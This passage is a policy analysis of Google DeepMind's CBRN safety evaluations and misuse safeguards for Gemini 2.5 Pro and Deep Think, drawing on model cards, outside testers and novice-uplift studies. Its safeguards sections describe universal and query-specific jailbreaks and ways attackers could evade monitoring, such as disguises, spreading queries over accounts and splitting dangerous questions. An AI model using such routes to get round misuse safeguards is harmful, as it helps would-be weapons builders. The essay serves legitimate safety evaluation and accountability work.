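On 6 May Google released a new version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06). The results table in the 9 May card has a separate column for this version, with "N/A" for CBRN. Google had not repeated the CBRN tests. It had repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests, because the previous version had reached an alert threshold in that area.

Google reasoned that the new version was "unlikely to reach a CCL" for CBRN because the 25 March version had stayed below the alert threshold. The safety buffer is meant to allow this kind of inference, which seems reasonable here given the other scores in the card. Between March and May, the model improved from 70.4% to 75.6% on one coding benchmark but fell by one percentage point on graduate-level science questions, and neither result suggests a large gain in biology.

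The table is less precise than the reasoning because its last column gives "CCL not reached" for both versions. For the March version, that result comes from a test, but for the May version it is a prediction based on the March version's test. A reader who looked only at this column would not know the difference. Google also made a weaker claim about the May version, stating only that it was unlikely to have reached the CCL, not that it was below the lower alert threshold.

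By June, *Gemini 2.5* had further extended the conclusion that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the CBRN level, applying it to every version up to that of 17 June, although the heading of the results table goes only as far as 5 June. Google states that the deceptive alignment tests used the March version, but does not identify the version that the CBRN experts examined. Since the CBRN passage hardly changed between May and June, the simplest explanation is that Google was still relying on the March results.

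### The outside testers

The technical report contains the only outside evidence on CBRN that Google published for this model. In May, Google had mentioned outside testers but said it would report "solely on internal evaluations". In June, it described the testers' work but did not name them, and this omission later drew separate complaints.

According to *Gemini 2.5*, the groups included civil society and commercial organisations, and Google paid them for their time. They had "a number of weeks" with the 05-06 version through AI Studio, Google's website for developers. Google asked them to devise their own methods, and they wrote their reports independently. They then gave Google their prompts and the model's answers. Google's own specialists, rather than the groups, rated the severity of those answers and noted whether any crossed a CCL.

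For chemical and biological weapons, one group had subject experts play attackers and plan a mission with the model's help. The model often gave accurate information about experiments and how to troubleshoot them, in some scenarios in detail, but the steps were too general to enable a malicious actor. For radiological and nuclear weapons, another assessment combined single questions covering every stage of an attack with longer conversations about the riskiest topics. The answers were again accurate but lacked the technical detail someone would need to act on them. That assessment did not measure uplift.

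These findings support Google's case. External testers, using methods they chose themselves, reached much the same view as Google's own experts and filled a gap Google had left on chemistry. They were somewhat more reassuring than Google's experts, who had found some answers potentially actionable. The two groups used different questions and different versions of the model, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

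How much they help depends on what the testers could do to the model. The testers could turn down or switch off the safety filters, as any developer can in AI Studio. But they had only black-box access, meaning they could send prompts and read the answers but could not get at the model's inner workings. They could not retrain it to remove the caution it had learned. A model could give answers that are "too broad and high level" because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge and has learned not to go into detail. Such answers would show that the model was below the CCL only if the reason was a lack of knowledge.

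Google also states that the outside testers examined an early version, not the final model that it made generally available in June. That is sensible for tests meant to gather "early insights", but applying their findings to the released model, like applying Google's internal results, requires assuming that versions a few weeks apart do not differ much.

### Whether the evidence supports the verdict

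The most direct criticism came on 9 June, a week before the technical report. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing test results in which their models appeared to do well, then declaring the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. He observed that Google's CBRN section gave results from six multiple-choice tests, but no comparison with human performance and no statement of what would change the company's mind. He could not tell whether Google believed that the model was weaker than a human expert, that it was safe even if it was stronger than one, or both.

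If Google thought the model knew less than an expert, the comparison by Reed and colleagues is strong evidence against that view. Google may instead have thought that a model can outscore experts on tests and still be of little use to an amateur. In that case, the scores are irrelevant and readers need to see the evidence about bottlenecks. The card contains this second argument, but its numbers would be relevant to the first.

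Stein-Perlman also argued that companies tend to be bad at elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and so underestimate what their models can do. One of his examples is Google's test of machine learning research. Google first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it to allow the same model several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the CBRN results would change as much with several attempts. There is some reason to expect a smaller change, because an amateur with several answers about a pathogen can't easily check which is best, whereas a program can often do that for attempts at a coding task.

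One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high thresholds, arguing that existing tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, and that this accounts for much of the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness. That is a fair reason to doubt that a high score means danger. But the defence rested on the view that current tests are "basically worthless as capability markers", and if so, they can't show that a model is safe either.

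In August, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that the companies had claimed their previous generation of models lacked dangerous capabilities, but "certainly didn't show that". He did not claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the CBRN level. He pointed readers to a related argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher.

Greenblatt thought it plausible that Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were each already above the relevant threshold in their own developer's framework. His main reason was that these models outperform expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered perhaps the best available test of the ability that matters most. He added that no publicly transparent test ruled out the danger. He offered a probability of 35% for a well-elicited version of o3 but gave none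 for Gemini. He stressed that he was not saying the models were likely to be above the threshold, and that much of his understanding of the subject was second-hand.

The best reply on Google's behalf is that its knowledge tests provide necessary but not sufficient evidence. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well someone answers written questions about laboratory problems. A virologist who scores lower than Gemini can still grow a virus, because the virologist has manual skill, a laboratory and years of practice at noticing when something has gone wrong. An amateur with Gemini's answers lacks all three. A mass-casualty attack also requires materials, production and delivery. Google's experts looked for this gap between knowledge and practical ability and reported finding it. The outside testers reported something similar.

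On this reading, Google may well have been right, and Greenblatt's own odds for o3 imply that a comparable model was more likely than not below the threshold. But Google's conclusion rests on the open-ended questions, and Google published no data from them, so even a reader who accepts the distinction between knowledge and practical help cannot judge how far short of practical help the model fell.

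Because some test details are too dangerous to publish, Greenblatt proposed that companies state their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally as numbers, and let independent experts with no stake in the outcome examine the confidential tests and publish their own conclusions. Google's outside testers worked independently and had the relevant expertise, but they tested the model themselves rather than auditing Google's tests, and the public has read their conclusions only in Google's summary.

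## August 2025: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches the early-warning threshold for CBRN

On 1 August 2025, about six weeks after the technical report on Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1. No earlier Gemini model had done so. Deep Think follows several lines of thought in parallel before it answers. Google offered it to subscribers of the paid Google AI Ultra plan, with a daily limit on requests, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

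Deep Think was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at hard reasoning. It scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google ran its full set of framework tests because of "exceptional differences" between Deep Think and the earlier models, but it did not specify those differences. The published scores were a good reason to test for weapons-related ability, but they are not evidence of it because they cover only mathematics, code and general knowledge.

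### What Google decided and what it left open

Google judged that Deep Think had enough technical knowledge "in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to reach the early-warning threshold, but had not determined whether the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL). The results table marks CBRN as "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" and all the other risk areas as "CCL not reached". Google promised further study but set no date.

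When Google released Deep Think, it could not rule out that the model had already reached the CCL. This was more serious than reaching only the alert threshold, which Google DeepMind says "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again". Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached only the alert threshold in cybersecurity.

Yet Google had not found that Deep Think could give a low-resourced actor the kind of help that the CCL describes. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met". The company did not update the original card, which is still dated 1 August 2025 in its list of model cards, so anyone who reads only that card will think the question is still open.

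Some press coverage confused the two thresholds. The Decoder reported that Deep Think had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which sounds like the CCL. It then wrote that the model "may have reached" the alert threshold, although Google was sure the model had reached that threshold and uncertain only about the CCL. It also said the alert meant that the model could significantly help low-resourced actors develop weapons of mass destruction, which is close to the definition of the CCL. A reader would think Google had possibly found that the model reached the CCL, which it had not, and would miss its definite finding about the alert threshold. Stein-Perlman was more accurate later that month, listing Google among four companies that said their most powerful models "might have dangerous biology capabilities".

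### What the fifteen experts estimated

The alert came mainly from a kind of test that Google had not reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had eight internal and seven external experts red-team the model on attack scenarios that together covered everything a low-resourced actor would need to carry out an attack. Google chose scenarios where its recurring tests had already given an early signal. It then surveyed the experts on how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed with the model's help, and how much time the attacker would save.

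The experts differed on how likely such an attack was to succeed without the model, but they estimated that Deep Think provides "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Google named this assessment and the model's general capabilities as the main reasons for the alert.

Google gives no figures for any of these estimates, and they are harder to interpret because the experts disagreed about the baseline. Suppose one expert thinks an amateur has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model, another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, and both think the model doubles it. They agree on the multiplier, but the first expert thinks the model adds a hundred times as much risk as the second does. Google's experts may have disagreed only about the baseline, or about the multiplier as well.

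In the definition of the CCL, "substantial" describes the increase in a person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The experts applied the word to parts of the process, and Google doesn't say whether those parts included any bottlenecks. That may be what Google still had to work out.

Choosing the scenarios that looked most worrying was sensible for an early warning, since one route is enough to make a model dangerous, but it makes the result a poor guide to the average scenario. The estimates are also specialists' opinions about what someone much less skilled could do, and no amateurs took part in the exercise.

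### The evidence against a higher verdict

Google also reported findings that count against Deep Think having reached the CCL. On Google's open-ended questions, the model still did not reliably or fully get users past all the key bottlenecks. The experts also found "remaining information gaps" in what it could provide.

The outside testers had only interim results when the card came out. They found that the model distilled complex questions well, planned better than before, and gave technical answers that were "sometimes actionable". But its answers varied, and some contained inconsistencies or mistakes that only an expert would notice. Such mistakes are a serious obstacle for an amateur, who might follow a wrong instruction for weeks without knowing why nothing works, but much less of one for a trained person. The importance of this finding therefore depends on whom Google counts as "low-resourced",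 a term it had left undefined.

Google added that outside groups had generally found its earlier models unable to turn knowledge into "actionable, end-to-end, and error-free protocols". This is reassuring about those models, but the CCL sets a much lower bar. It requires only significant assistance and a substantial increase in ability, so a model could reach it without being able to produce an error-free protocol for a whole attack.

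Finally, Google pointed out that real attacks are difficult and prone to failure. An attacker needs restricted tools and materials, as well as specialised knowledge and skills. A chatbot might supply the knowledge, but even a very capable one can't supply restricted materials, which limits how much it can help.

Google tested the model without the extra protections it put in place at launch. That was the right choice, because CCLs are defined without regard to safeguards, but it leaves open whether the tested model still had its ordinary training to refuse dangerous requests. Both the missing protections and any refusal training affect how far these results apply to the released product.

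Google also tested a preliminary implementation of Deep Think, which had a slightly different prompt for the thinking stage. Google later changed how it ran the model so that it could handle longer answers better. Google does not believe these differences meaningfully affect its assessment, and that seems plausible for most purposes. However, experts judged the open-ended answers partly on completeness, and a version that handles long answers better could give more complete ones. According to The Decoder, the version in the Gemini app also used Google Search and code execution automatically. Google does not state whether the CBRN testers had those tools.

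### The two verdicts side by side

Much of the CBRN section in the Deep Think card repeats the wording Google used for Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, so readers can separate changes in evidence from changes in judgement or phrasing.

| Subject | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 May | Deep Think, 1 August | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCL reached? | "No" | "More evaluation needed to determine if CCL reached" | Judgement |
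| Alert threshold | Not reached | Reached | Judgement |
| Google's expert red teaming | None reported | Fifteen experts | Evidence |
| Uplift compared with searching | "incremental uplift" | "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" | Evidence and judgement |
| Multiple-choice tests | "statistically higher scores" than earlier models | "higher scores" than earlier models | Evidence, perhaps also phrasing |
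| Accuracy of open-ended answers | Often "more detailed and accurate" | Often "more detailed and sometimes more accurate" | Evidence |
| Best open-ended answers | "potentially actionable" | "potentially actionable and practically realistic" | Evidence |
| Progress past bottlenecks | Not "consistently or completely" through all of them | The same words | Nothing |
| Areas of detailed knowledge | "biological, radiological and nuclear domains" | "CBRN domains" | Apparently only phrasing |

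The row on bottlenecks shows the clearest change in Google's reasoning. In May, Google argued that the model had not reached the CCL mainly because it did not get users consistently or completely past the bottlenecks. In August, Google reported the same failure in the same words, but no longer treated it as enough to rule the CCL out.

That change is defensible because the sentence describes the results of the open-ended questions, and by August Google also had the experts' estimates, which suggested the opposite. But the change also weakens the May conclusion. If a model that falls short at the bottlenecks may still have reached the CCL, that shortfall alone could not have ruled out the CCL for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google would have needed another reason, such as a finding that the model gave only modest help elsewhere. In May it did describe the uplift as "incremental", but it reported no exercise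 like the one that later led its experts to use the word "substantial".

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post from 2026, argues that even companies acting in good faith are biased towards concluding that their models have not crossed a biorisk threshold. No company can ethically test whether its model helps someone build and use a biological weapon, so all its evidence is indirect. A company needs evidence of something close to the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold defined by that outcome, but only has to point to one missing piece to conclude that it has not. The post proposes warning levels between the main thresholds, with triggers that companies can measure.

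The post is about Anthropic's thresholds, but Google's May argument fits the pattern well. The Deep Think card fits it less well, because the same piece was still missing and Google did not use that to reach a "no". Google's alert threshold is roughly the kind of warning level the post recommends, but it lacks the advance commitment to measurable triggers that the post also proposes. Google has never published what triggers the CBRN alert, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard in May and August.

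Google dropped the word "statistically" from its claim about the multiple-choice scores, which may mean that some of the gains were within the margin of error, though the change may not be meaningful. It also made a weaker claim about the accuracy of the open-ended answers than it had in May. Judged by the standard tests alone, the step from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Deep Think might have looked fairly ordinary.

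Google repeated that its internal open-ended questions did not cover chemistry, so the change from "biological, radiological and nuclear" to "CBRN" does not necessarily mean that Google had started to test chemical knowledge in more depth. The fifteen experts may have examined chemical scenarios, but Google does not say which types of weapon their scenarios covered.

### Did the safety buffer work?

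In May and June, Google had inferred from Gemini 2.5 Pro's result that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CCL. Deep Think came out a little over four months after the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that inference was based on. Deep Think's result is about as direct a test of the buffer as there is in Google's published documents.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that the CCL is 100 and the alert threshold is 70. In the spring, Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below 70, and the 30-point buffer was meant to ensure that no model reached 100 before the next round of tests. In August, Google placed Deep Think at 70 or above and could not rule out 100. If the true figure was 75, the system worked, because Google got its warning well before the model reached the CCL. If it was 100, capability had crossed the entire buffer between one model and the next, and Google got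 its warning only after the model had reached the CCL.

In November, Google concluded that the CCL had not been met, which supports the more favourable reading. By Google's own assessment, its spring prediction was right. But Google needed further analysis after release to establish this, and when it launched Deep Think it did not know whether the buffer had been enough.

That uncertainty matters because a 30-point buffer is useful only if the testers can distinguish 70 from 100. If a model that tests at the alert threshold might equally be at the CCL, the alert no longer gives Google time to prepare for the CCL. Google could lower the alert threshold or make its tests more precise, and it used expert red teaming to try to improve precision.

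The red teaming also makes the two models harder to compare. Google wrote that its "evolving evaluations process" had improved its ability to identify areas of significant uplift. So Deep Think faced tougher testing than Gemini 2.5 Pro had, at least from Google's own experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro might also have reached the alert threshold if the same fifteen people had tested it. In that case, ability would not have jumped dramatically between spring and August, but the assurance Google gave in May would have been based on a mistake.

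Some evidence suggests that the model itself improved. Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models to the same open-ended questions from Google. Outside testers had found the steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers on chemical and biological weapons too general to enable an attacker, whereas the interim results for Deep Think describe specific and sometimes actionable help. Google doesn't say whether the same groups tested both models. The most likely explanation is that both the model and the test changed, but the published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

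Google said it tested Deep Think under the framework's separate provision for models that might show an exceptional increase in capability, rather than on the regular schedule. The provision worked as intended, because Google noticed that the model was unusually strong, ran the full tests, and found a reason for concern before launch. If Google had relied only on the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have inferred that Deep Think raised no concern, as it had for the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

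Google assumes that progress is smooth relative to inputs. Deep Think doesn't clearly violate this assumption, because it spends more computation on each answer and went through new training to make use of it. But others might have been able to get part of that gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder notes that researchers had already experimented with similar ways of making a model explore several lines of reasoning, and a skilled user could have tried some of them on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google intends its tests to cover such additions, but it doesn't report using any in its CBRN tests of that model.

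### What Google withheld

Google said it withheld the details of its threat models "to prevent misuse". These models describe how an attacker might proceed and where the bottlenecks lie. This is a good reason, since such details could guide an attacker.

The reason does not extend easily to everything else that Google left out. It did not publish:

- the experts' estimates of how much the model raises the chance of success, or of how much time it saves;
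- how widely those estimates varied;
- the alert threshold, or how Google combined the experts' views with its other tests to decide that the model had reached it;
- the result that would settle whether the model had reached the CCL.

An attacker would learn very little from an average of fifteen estimates if Google did not tie it to a particular weapon or step. Everyone else would benefit greatly from knowing whether "substantial" meant that success was 20% more likely or ten times more likely. A precise alert threshold might be more sensitive if it referred to particular steps, but Google could describe the kind of judgement it requires without naming those steps.

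Google disclosed more about the experts than it had in the spring. It gave their number and said how many came from outside the company, neither of which it had done for the open-ended questions.

### Tests with real novices

Google's experts had to imagine what an amateur could do with a model's help, but two independent studies from the same period measured it, one with written and computer-based tasks and the other in a laboratory. Both compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet, a baseline close to the one in the CCL. Participants in both could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but neither study names Deep Think as an available model.

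*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six of the sets, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on the two longer sets, each either with AI throughout or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Those with AI could use models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and compare the models' answers.

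Access to AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while expert virologists without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

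The exception was a long virology task, on which people without AI scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%), though the difference was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI was less useful there because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer. Still, it is weak evidence that much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right information.

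On most of the tests, the best models working alone did better than the novices using them. The novices evidently weren't getting everything they could from the models, and might get more with practice. Safeguards seem to have done little to stop them, since 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

The study's main weakness is its small number of participants. Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 447*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, that the small sample makes it hard to know whether the gains on the shorter tests would replicate. Participants also inevitably knew whether they had AI, and the overall results do not separate Gemini's contribution from that of the other models.

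The study bears on the Deep Think alert because it supports the claim that models of that generation could give people a lot of relevant technical knowledge they lacked. It also raises doubt about Google's earlier decision to place Gemini 2.5 Pro below the alert threshold, since that model was among those the novices used to make these gains. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been closer to the threshold than Google's wording suggested if the threshold is mainly about knowledge. But scores on written tests can't show that a model has reached the threshold if it requires evidence of practical help with an attack.

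The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested practical help directly by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without AI. From late June to late August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions attempting five tasks that together stood in for a longer virology procedure. They worked alone, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

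The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

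Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model they devised after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they did not complete them, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

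One reason for the modest effect seems to be that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Participants also struggled to get correct answers on the task that required the most specific technical detail, and would often not have known an answer was wrong. The outside testers reported the same weakness in Deep Think.

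The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, nearly three times the share that did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because newer models, added tools and more experienced users could change the effect. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges, which made the test more severe. But most participants were undergraduates who could use the models only during sessions, whereas a determined attacker could practise for longer. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it did not test whether an amateur could obtain them.

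This is all consistent with Google's alert, because an early warning is supposed to come before a model can get amateurs through the practical work, and Google based its alert on technical knowledge in certain stages. The trial is more relevant to the question Google left open, whether the model had reached the CCL, and it favours the view that mid-2025 models were below that level. It can't settle the question for Deep Think, which was probably more capable than the Gemini model the participants used. A larger trial couldn't settle it either as long as Google gives no figure for "a substantial increase in ability", because it would be unclear whether a 1.4-fold improvement, or even a 2.6-fold one, qualifies.

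## August 2025: what the Deep Think card said about its protections

Google released Deep Think without knowing whether the model had reached CBRN Uplift Level 1, so the safety of the release depended on the model's protections. Google DeepMind wrote in the card that it was taking "a precautionary approach" and had added measures that "address the risks we have identified". It described them in a short table and about a page of text. None of its own CBRN test results come from the model with these measures in place.

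### The measures one by one

**Threat modelling** is the basis for the other protections. Google's specialists and outside partners worked out how a low-resourced attacker might proceed and looked for the bottleneck steps, which Google describes as highly complex and crucial to success. This lets Google concentrate on blocking answers that would "materially assist" an attack and leave ordinary science questions alone. Google did not disclose how many attack routes the experts considered, who the partners were, or whether anyone checked the list for gaps. Filters and reviewers may miss a route that is missing from the list. Google also doesn't say whether the protections cover all four types of weapon equally. In a footnote to his August post, Stein-Perlman guessed that the company mostly meant biology.

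**Model-level and system-level interventions** are meant to stop dangerous answers from reaching the user. In general, a model-level intervention changes the model itself, for example by training it to refuse, while a system-level one adds protections outside the model, such as a separate classifier that reads each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Google doesn't say which kinds it uses. It mentions "safety filtering" in its general list of mitigations, which has the same six items as in April, and refers elsewhere to "realtime" mitigations, so a live filter of some kind seems likely. It doesn't report what share of dangerous requests get through or what share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake.

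The card's only figures on how the model handles improper requests concern Google's general content rules. Deep Think's rate of rule-breaking in text was 16.3% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, apparently in percentage points. Its score for following instructions while remaining safe was 9.9% worse, because it sometimes refused harmless requests. Google does not say whether the CBRN interventions were on during these tests.

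Google adds that its rate limits, together with the interventions, make it "substantially harder" to extract harmful information, but it doesn't state the limits. Limiting requests also only loosely limits how much information a user can get, since Deep Think can produce up to 192,000 tokens, or well over 100,000 words, in one answer.

**Usage monitoring** has two tiers. An automated process flags possible misuse, and then people, including CBRN specialists, read the flagged prompts and answers. Google runs this system offline, so it can use slower and more powerful methods than a live filter could, but the user may already have the answer by the time anyone notices. Google does not report how much of the traffic the system covers, how much misuse it misses or how long a flagged exchange waits for a reviewer.

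Error rates affect reviewers' workload. If people sent a million prompts a day (an invented figure) and the automated tier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have a thousand harmless exchanges to read every day. Google could reduce that load by making the system less sensitive, but the system would then miss more real misuse.

**Account enforcement** follows human review. Google writes that "egregious true positive misuse" is "subject to potential account enforcement", which can include disabling the account. This commits Google to very little, because a reviewer must confirm the misuse, it must be egregious, and even then Google may not act. Google doesn't say what happens after less egregious misuse, or what stops a banned user from opening another account. The price of the Ultra plan is some obstacle, though probably a small one for someone planning a mass-casualty attack.

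**Red teaming of the mitigations** means trying to defeat the protections, and it is separate from the expert red teaming that led to the alert. Google says its testers do this continually and look for both query-specific jailbreaks, which get an answer to one dangerous question, and universal ones, which work on nearly any question. It uses what they find to improve the protections. It does not report whether anyone succeeded, how long it took, how many people tried, or whether any of them came from outside the company.

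Google also doesn't say which products the protections cover. The benchmark scores in the card come from the Gemini app, where Google controls every layer between the user and the model. Developers using Gemini 2.5 Pro through AI Studio could turn off its adjustable safety filters, so it's unclear whether the CBRN protections would apply in the same way if Google offered Deep Think to developers.

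The last measure is **security against theft** of the model's weights. Google states that its security is already "aligned with RAND SL2", the second of RAND's five levels and the one Google's framework recommends for this CCL. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that such references are to RAND's security principles, not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. Readers can therefore tell from the claim which standard Google is aiming at, but not which controls it has in place.

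### Why Google expects to catch an attacker

Most of these measures are based on the argument that creating a CBRN weapon is complex and takes a long time, so an attacker would need "many interactions" with the model to make substantial progress. Filters and rate limits force the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt gives the monitoring system another chance to detect the attacker. Google can then disable the account before the attacker has everything they need.

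Monitoring that misses most dangerous exchanges can still catch most attackers if they need enough exchanges. Suppose it catches only 2% of dangerous exchanges, each independently of the others. An attacker who needs 10 exchanges then has an 18% chance of being caught, while one who needs 100 has an 87% chance.

But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that fools the automated reviewer once will probably fool it again. If half of all attackers had a disguise that always worked, Google could catch at most half of them, however many questions they asked. Attackers could also spread their questions over several accounts, or break a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts.

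The number of interactions is uncertain too. A weapons project may take months, but the dangerous part of the conversation with Deep Think may be short. Someone could get the routine material from textbooks or another chatbot and use Deep Think only at the step where they were stuck. Google's own experts had found substantial uplift in only some parts of the process. The argument depends on how many exchanges those parts require, which Google does not estimate.

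*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could quantify this kind of argument. Three of the six researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute. They imagine a company whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them while the company records how long each success takes. Another team measures how long a ban delays an attacker.

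The company then works out how far the safeguards slow an attacker down. Let *r* be the number of harmful requests the attacker gets answered, *Q* the number they could make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the extra days they spend evading safeguards to get all *r* answers. If *U(t)* is the chance of success after *t* days with the unprotected model, and *S(t)* the chance with the protected one, then:

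S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q)

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. The company calculates expected yearly harm by combining this delay with estimates of how many people try each year, how long they persist before giving up and how much damage a success would do. It can then compare the result with the harm expected if the model did not exist.

In an invented example, an attacker needs 200 answers and can get 10 a day from an unprotected model, so the project takes 20 days. If safeguards mean that every answer takes an extra day of evasion, the project takes 220 days, and many people would give up. If the attacker instead spends 10 days finding a universal jailbreak that then works every time, the project takes 30 days. The number of interactions is the same in both cases, but the safeguards add only 10 days in the second. Needing many interactions therefore slows an attacker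 much only if evasion takes time throughout the project, or if monitoring catches the jailbreak while it is in use.

To test Google's argument, an outsider would need to know:

- how many exchanges an attacker needs at the steps where Deep Think helps most;
- how long skilled red teamers take to get a dangerous answer, and whether they have found a universal jailbreak;
- how often monitoring catches dangerous exchanges, including disguised ones;
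- how long Google takes to act after a flag, and to repair a weakness once it knows of one;
- how quickly a banned user can start again.

The card contains none of these figures. It says Google can update its interventions "rapidly", but whether that is fast enough depends on the attack. Clymer and colleagues allow their imaginary company a month to respond, which is enough because in their simulation risk passes the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears. They add that a month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they accept that a safety case like theirs is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm.

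As they acknowledge, their model is simple and its inputs are very uncertain. Google did not have to use it, but a more qualitative argument would still need at least rough answers to the same questions.

### The safety case that Google did not publish

Google may have answered some of these questions privately. According to the card, the company wrote an internal safety case based on the mitigations and the red-teaming results, and the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) reviewed it before launch. Google did not publish the safety case or a summary of its reasoning.

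Version 2 of the framework doesn't require publication. In one respect, Google went further than the framework required. A safety case is required only when a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), and Google had not decided whether Deep Think had, but it cautiously treated the model as one that might have.

On other points, readers can't tell how closely Google followed the framework. The safety case should consider the likelihood and consequences of misuse, but the card gives no estimate of either. A governance body must find the safety case "adequate" before general availability, but the card says only that the RSC "reviewed" it. The RSC also makes release decisions, so it presumably approved the safety case, but Google does not say whether the RSC set conditions or how much risk it thought remained.

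The framework requires further red teaming and threat modelling after release, and the card describes both as ongoing. Google DeepMind suggests that periodic reviews of the protections draw on incidents of misuse, further tests, and "statistics about our intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes". If Google follows that suggestion, it will have many of the aggregate figures missing from the card.

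The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which predates the card, recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe them, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessment, and justify why all this is sufficient. Google outlined the first two and said that testing would continue, but did not publish its evidence or justification. The institute accepts that some details are too commercially sensitive to share with everyone, but it wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence and sees value in publishing redacted versions of the justification. Google does not mention anyone outside the company reading its safety case.

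### "Load-bearing" safeguards

Four weeks after the launch, on 27 August, Stein-Perlman argued that the lack of such evidence now mattered much more. A company can show that a model is safe by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that it is safe even if it has them. Until that spring, he wrote, AI companies had relied on the first argument. Now Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, so their claims of safety depended on safeguards, which he called "load-bearing" in his title.

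That is a fair description of Deep Think. If Google's tests had clearly placed the model below the CCL, weak filters would have mattered much less for this risk. Because the tests left the question open, readers can't judge whether the release was safe without knowing whether the filters, monitoring and security work.

Stein-Perlman wrote that Google had given "almost no information" on protections against misuse by users. He believed that Google used classifiers, but noted that Google didn't even say in the card that they block bad outputs, let alone how robust they are. His description of the card is accurate. Outsiders therefore could not verify Google's protections, though these may still have been strong.

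He thought Google's claim to have reached RAND's security level 2 was unsupported but "totally credible". He also thought level 2 was too low, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them, or a more sophisticated thief might sell them or store them carelessly. In either case, people who could never have stolen the model themselves would end up with it. He considered level 3 appropriate for the models of the time.

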